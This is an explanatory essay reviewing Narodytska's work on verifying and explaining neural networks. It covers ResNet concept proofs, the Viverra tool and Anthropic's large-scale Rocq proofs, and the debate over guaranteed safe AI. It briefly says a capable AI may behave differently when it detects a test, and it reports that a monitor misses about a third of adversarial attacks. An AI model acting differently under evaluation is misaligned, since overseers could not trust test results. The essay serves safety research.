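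De Palma and colleagues also changed what counts as an explanation. On a network of this size, the verifier often runs out of time, and earlier methods then put the pixel being checked into the explanation. The new definition separates three groups: pixels that provably do not matter, pixels for which the verifier found a change that flips the answer, and pixels it could not settle. For handwritten digits, the average explanation had 457 pixels, of which 207 had a known counterexample and 249 were unsettled. Computing an explanation took 74 minutes per image, compared with four hours under the old definition. For small colour photographs, the time fell from seven hours to just under two. Each average is over three images.

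The growth in network size makes the progress look somewhat greater than it is, because the guarantee is now weaker. In 2018, the pixels outside the explanation could take any value, but in the 2025 experiments on digits, each could change by at most a quarter of the brightness range. An explanation of this kind is a robustness proof for part of a picture, so it has the same narrow scope.

Theoretical results make a general shortcut for explaining single predictions unlikely. Bassan and colleagues show that finding a minimal probabilistic explanation of one prediction is NP-hard for neural networks, even when the probabilities come from a fixed dataset. Explaining the model as a whole is easier. The aim is then to find a set of features that, averaged over many inputs, mostly determines the prediction, and with a fixed dataset a program can find a minimal set in polynomial time. Koriche and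 Bounia object that any such dataset covers a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Their algorithm covers the whole input space, with a small chance of failure, but it assumes that the features are independent. Neither result explains a single prediction, such as why the bank refused a particular loan.

### Agua and Narodytska's own practice

Narodytska has also worked on explanations that come with no proof. *Agua* (Patel, Han and colleagues, 2025), which she wrote with three co-authors, describes a tool for engineers who run computer networks. The tool explains the neural networks that choose the quality of a video stream, control congestion or detect attacks.

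In one case, a controller picked a low video quality although the viewer's buffer was recovering. An earlier tool, Trustee, explained the choice with a path through a decision tree that had seven tests on quantities such as past buffer levels. The main reason in Agua's explanation was "Extreme Network Degradation". To produce such explanations, the researchers had a language model draw up a list of concepts from survey papers, and an engineer can edit this list. They then trained a second model to imitate the controller in two steps. The first step turns the controller's internal state into a score for each concept. The second adds up the scores with fixed weights to predict the controller's output, and these weighted scores are the explanation.

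Agua offers no guarantee, but its fidelity, meaning how closely the imitation matches the controller, was measured at between 93% and 99% in the three applications. Even where the two models agree, the imitation may reach the answer in a different way. In *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions*, Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst add that Agua assumes its list of concepts is complete and provides no way to check this, so an explanation can look plausible and leave out something that mattered. Narodytska and her co-authors had found the same fault in Anchor's explanation of the pit viper.

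Her practice is therefore less strict than the 2019 audit might suggest. Patel and colleagues wanted reasons that an engineer could act on, which a proof about seven buffer readings would not have provided. This fits her 2018 remark that verifying stated properties is one way among others to decide whether to trust a network.

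## Third case: specifying what to prove, and the wider safety debate

A solver can prove a property only after someone has written it down precisely. Local robustness is easy to write down because it starts from one picture that a person has already labelled. But most people want a network that recognizes trucks to answer "truck" whenever a picture shows one. The postcondition is still simple ("the label is 'truck'"), but the precondition must pick out every picture of a truck by its pixel values alone. Trucks come in any colour and at any angle, and some are half hidden behind a bus. A formula that covered all of these pictures and no others would itself be a truck detector, and there would be no more reason to trust it than the network.

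A proof is therefore only as useful as its specification, the precise statement of the property to be proved. Since her 2018 call to look beyond robustness, Narodytska has co-written two papers that try to get richer specifications from other AI models, one for image classifiers and one for AI-written code.

### Specifications made of concepts

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, do not try to define a truck. They state what should be true inside the network when it answers "truck", for example:

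predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

This means that whenever the network labels a picture as a truck, its internal representation of the picture is closer to the concept "wheels" than to the concept "ears". Their specification language, Con_spec, has only two kinds of basic statement: predictions and comparisons between concepts. Users can combine these statements with "and", "or" and "not".

The researchers define the concepts using CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns any picture or sentence into a vector of 512 numbers, and its training pushes the vectors for a picture and its caption to point in the same direction. The researchers represent "metallic" by averaging the vectors for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". The cosine of the angle between a picture's vector and this average measures how strongly the picture shows the concept.

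The researchers checked the image classifier ResNet18. Its encoder turns a picture into 512 numbers, w, and its single-layer head turns those into a score for each of ten classes. ResNet18's numbers do not mean the same as CLIP's, so the researchers fitted a map, z = Mw + d, choosing M and d to bring z as close as possible to CLIP's numbers on the training pictures. On test pictures, the map accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's numbers.

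The map makes the solver's job easy. Let q₁ and q₂ be the directions for "wheels" and "ears", each scaled to length 1. Then "wheels > ears" means:

(z · q₁)/‖z‖ > (z · q₂)/‖z‖

The length ‖z‖ cancels, which leaves z · (q₁ − q₂) > 0, a linear inequality in z and therefore in w. The condition that the head predicts "truck" is also a set of linear inequalities, one for each of the other nine classes. The solver searches for a w that satisfies these nine but violates the first inequality. Each search took a few seconds at most.

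### Results on RIVAL10

RIVAL10 is a set of 26,000 photographs in ten classes, annotated by people with 18 attributes. The researchers treated an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of that class's training photographs had it. Pairing the six relevant attributes for trucks with the twelve irrelevant ones gives 72 comparisons, such as "metallic > tail", and the ten classes together give 522. The researchers tried to prove only the comparisons that were true for more than 95% of training photographs.

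They proved each comparison only within a box, which sets a lowest and a highest value for each of the 512 numbers in w, because most possible inputs are not meaningful pictures and produce useless counterexamples. The violations were largest in a box drawn around all the pictures that the network labelled as trucks, and smaller in a box drawn around only the correctly labelled ones. Splitting the truck pictures into 11 groups with similar internal patterns gave smaller boxes and smaller violations, and different boxes satisfied different properties. Every property held in two of the 11, but each of those contained only a single point.

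Mangal and colleagues compare these results to local robustness proofs, which is fair. Their conclusion that proofs are possible "even for very large models such as ResNet or CLIP" needs a qualification. In the ResNet experiment, the solver analysed only the head, which has 5,120 of the network's about 11 million weights, so the proof does not cover the encoder.

Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee also depends on CLIP's concepts and on the map. They tested both on the RIVAL10 test pictures, and for trucks most of the expected comparisons came out true, except those involving "text". But ResNet labelled one ship as a frog, while CLIP classified it correctly. When the researchers passed ResNet's numbers for that picture through the map, CLIP's classifier also labelled it as a frog, which they took as evidence that the map does not align the two models faithfully.

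In a 2025 follow-up, *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath, Narodytska and colleagues interpret the same pattern differently. They assume the map is good and attribute the pattern to ResNet's encoder. But a bad map would produce the same pattern as a bad encoder, so their diagnosis depends on the map being good.

The follow-up uses concepts for debugging and monitoring, without proofs. ResNet mislabelled 163 test pictures, and CLIP labelled 145 of them correctly. The method attributed 61 of those 145 errors to the encoder and 84 to the head. To check this, the researchers scrambled a few weights in one part of the network at a time. The method attributed 91% of the resulting errors to the damaged part when it was the encoder, and 98% when it was the head.

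They then attacked the pictures with changes of up to eight shades per pixel, and ResNet misclassified every one. They used the method to trace 93% of these errors to the encoder, the part that the 2024 proofs left out. For attacked pictures that ResNet wrongly labelled as trucks, most of the truck comparisons still held. A property like "predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears" can therefore hold for a picture of a frog, because it relates the label to the network's internal representation, not to the picture.

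Hu and colleagues also built a monitor that compares the concepts in each new picture with the patterns typical of clean and attacked ones. It caught 68% of the pictures altered by this attack and passed 79% of the clean ones. It could be a useful warning system, but it would still miss about a third of these attacks.

### Viverra: code that comes with proved facts

Programs are easier to specify than pictures, because a statement such as "this array is in ascending order" has an exact meaning in terms of the program's variables. Someone still has to write the statement, and people who ask a language model for code rarely do. Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026), in *VIVERRA*, had the language model write it. Narodytska is one of the tool's four authors. A user describes a task in English, for instance sorting up to 100 numbers by bubble sort, and the tool then works through six steps:

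1. The language model lists properties that the program should have, such as "after all passes complete, the array is sorted".
2. It writes a C program under rules that make verification easier. The program may not use recursion or request memory as it runs, and every loop must have a fixed limit.
3. It adds the properties to the code as assertions, conditions that must be true whenever the program reaches that line.
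4. It lowers the limits in the code so that no loop runs more than five times.
5. Bounded model checkers, which examine every execution up to a set number of loop passes, look for one that breaks an assertion.
6. The language model translates each proved assertion into an English comment, which goes into the original program.

In step 5, the tool first tries to prove each assertion on its own. If that fails, it tries again, assuming all the earlier assertions are true. A fact proved this way is conditional, and its comment lists any unproved assertions it depends on. The paper's two theorems state that an unconditional fact holds in every execution of the reduced program, and that a conditional fact holds in every execution where its assumptions are true.

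The specification is partial because the assertions cover only some of what the user asked for. Verification is also best-effort, since the tool checks a reduced program instead of the original and keeps whatever it can prove within a time limit. Wu and colleagues see these compromises as a practical middle ground between testing and a complete proof.

They tried the tool on 17 tasks. The table gives six of them and the total.

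| Program | Assertions | Proved | Proved conditionally | Not proved | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 s |
| Tic-tac-toe | 85 | 85 | 0 | 0 | 22 s |
| Gaussian elimination | 17 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 140 s |
| Fractional knapsack | 23 | 15 | 4 | 4 | 879 s |
| 4×4 sudoku | 49 | 43 | 0 | 6 | 2,078 s |
| Addition in bases 2 to 10 | 23 | 9 | 0 | 14 | 13 s |
| All 17 tasks | 514 | 474 | 5 | 35 | 5,379 s |

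The tool proved 92% of the assertions. The 14 failures in the addition program were false alarms, because the checkers approximated some operations and so found counterexamples that the real program cannot produce. The Sudoku program was slow to check because some of its assertions concern all the rows, columns and subgrids at once.

### Whether the proved facts help

Wu and colleagues tested whether the comments help people understand code. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions, each about one proved assertion, and recruited crowdworkers with a background in information technology to answer them. For each question, at least 20 people saw the program with the comments and at least 20 others saw it without them, for about 400 completions in total.

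Participants with the comments were more accurate on eight of the ten questions and equally accurate on the other two. The researchers report results question by question and do not calculate an overall effect. On a question about the order in which a program prints a graph's vertices, accuracy rose from 40% to 100%, while the average time rose from 82 to 96 seconds. Among people who answered correctly, those with comments were faster on six questions.

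The improvement is real but expected, since each question was about a fact stated in one of the comments. The study shows that people read and use the comments, but it does not test whether the comments help anyone find a bug or lead people to trust a faulty program. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the risk of misplaced trust and recommend using the comments alongside testing and human review.

The reduced loop limits leave part of the tic-tac-toe game unverified. The task asks for a main loop that plays one turn per pass, so with five passes the game stops after five turns, but filling the board takes nine. The proofs of all 85 assertions therefore cover no game that ends in a draw, and they do not rule out a mistake that appears only on a full board.

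An assertion can also be true but check very little. For bubble sort, one of the English properties was that the swap counter equals the number of swaps. The language model turned this into an assertion that `*total_swaps` equals `local_total_swaps` and placed it directly after the line that copies the second variable into the first, so it would hold even if the program miscounted its swaps. The paper's other example for this program, that the array ends up sorted, would hold even if the program replaced every number with zero.

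The proof also does not cover the language model's steps. The model writes the assertions, reduces the limits and translates the results into English, and it could make a mistake in any of these. The researchers cannot yet measure how meaningful the assertions are, and list this as future work.

### The 123-library project

Wu and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that a complete formal proof for every generated program is impractical, even with help from language models. They cite two papers for this, from 2022 and 2023. In October, Anthropic, working with the verification start-up Theorem, reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. By comparison, verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel took experts about 20 person-years.

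The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs and check for crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, software converted these tests into formal specifications, which Claude had to prove. The proofs came to about 180 million lines of Rocq, a language in which a computer checks every step. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat.

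According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these test programs and show that each exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The guarantee applies within a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so it does not cover faults in a real chip. It also does not cover functions that the tests never call.

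A 64 MB input can make a program repeat a loop millions of times, far beyond Viverra's limit of five. A bounded model checker has to write out each pass, but a proof in Rocq can use induction. If a property holds before the loop and each pass preserves it, it holds after any number of passes. This undermines the reason Wu and colleagues gave for settling for bounded checks. They had suggested AI-driven proof assistants as a next step, which now looks much more practical than it did in May.

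But the two projects prove different kinds of property. "Does not crash" makes sense for any program, so nobody has to work out what each library is for, but an image decoder that turned every picture upside down could satisfy it. Claude also proved a stronger result, that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows RFC 1950. This was possible because engineers had already published that standard. A request typed into a coding assistant comes with no such document, a gap that Viverra's assertions are meant to fill.

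Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives a good reason to let language models write proofs: a small, trusted checker rejects every invalid one, so it does not matter if the model hallucinates. No program can similarly check that a specification matches what the user meant. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification and modelling. Their company sells verification services, which gives them an interest in this conclusion, but Viverra's swap counter is a good example of the problem. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but gets little reassurance from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people use the phrase for very different things.

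### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof from programs to the effects that AI systems have on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can be a probability. For a system π, a world model W and a specification S, the claim might be:

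Pr( π violates S in W ) ≤ δ

The argument for proof is that testing is limited, especially for a capable system, which may behave differently when it detects a test. A proof would also let outsiders check a safety claim without trusting the developer.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs give strong guarantees about systems of symbols, not about the physical world. Suppose an AI system controls a machine that makes DNA. A proof that it never makes a sequence on a given list concerns only strings of letters, but proving that it never makes anything harmful would require a model of how any possible sequence acts in a human body, which biologists don't have.

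The software results of 2025 and 2026 help the supporters with one of their three parts. Anthropic's project contains a small version of all three: the world model is a processor and an operating system, the specification is the absence of crashes, and Rocq does the checking. AI has made the proof far easier to produce, but it has done much less for the world model and the specification, which are the parts Dickson doubts. A processor is also unusually easy to model, because engineers designed it to follow a written description.

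Narodytska has made no known public statement on this debate, or on catastrophic AI risk, alignment or regulation. Her published claims are much narrower. She claims that a particular network or program has a stated property for a stated set of inputs, and such claims could all be right even if nobody ever managed to specify harm.

Her work on concepts runs into a small version of Dickson's objection. Mangal and colleagues wanted to prove their properties only for realistic pictures, but had to use boxes because nobody knows how to define the set of realistic pictures mathematically, which they call an unsolved problem. If researchers cannot yet describe the set of realistic truck photographs, they are a long way from modeling everything an AI system might do to the world.

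Supporters can reply that a useful guarantee does not need a model of everything. It can cover a system that does one task in a restricted setting, and the model can include more possibilities than really exist, as a precaution. Narodytska's work on job schedulers is close to this, because the network's surroundings are a queue of computing jobs that a program can describe exactly. The reply is convincing for controllers in engineered settings such as data centres, but much weaker for a general-purpose assistant that acts on the open internet, where neither the surroundings nor the acceptable effects have a written description.
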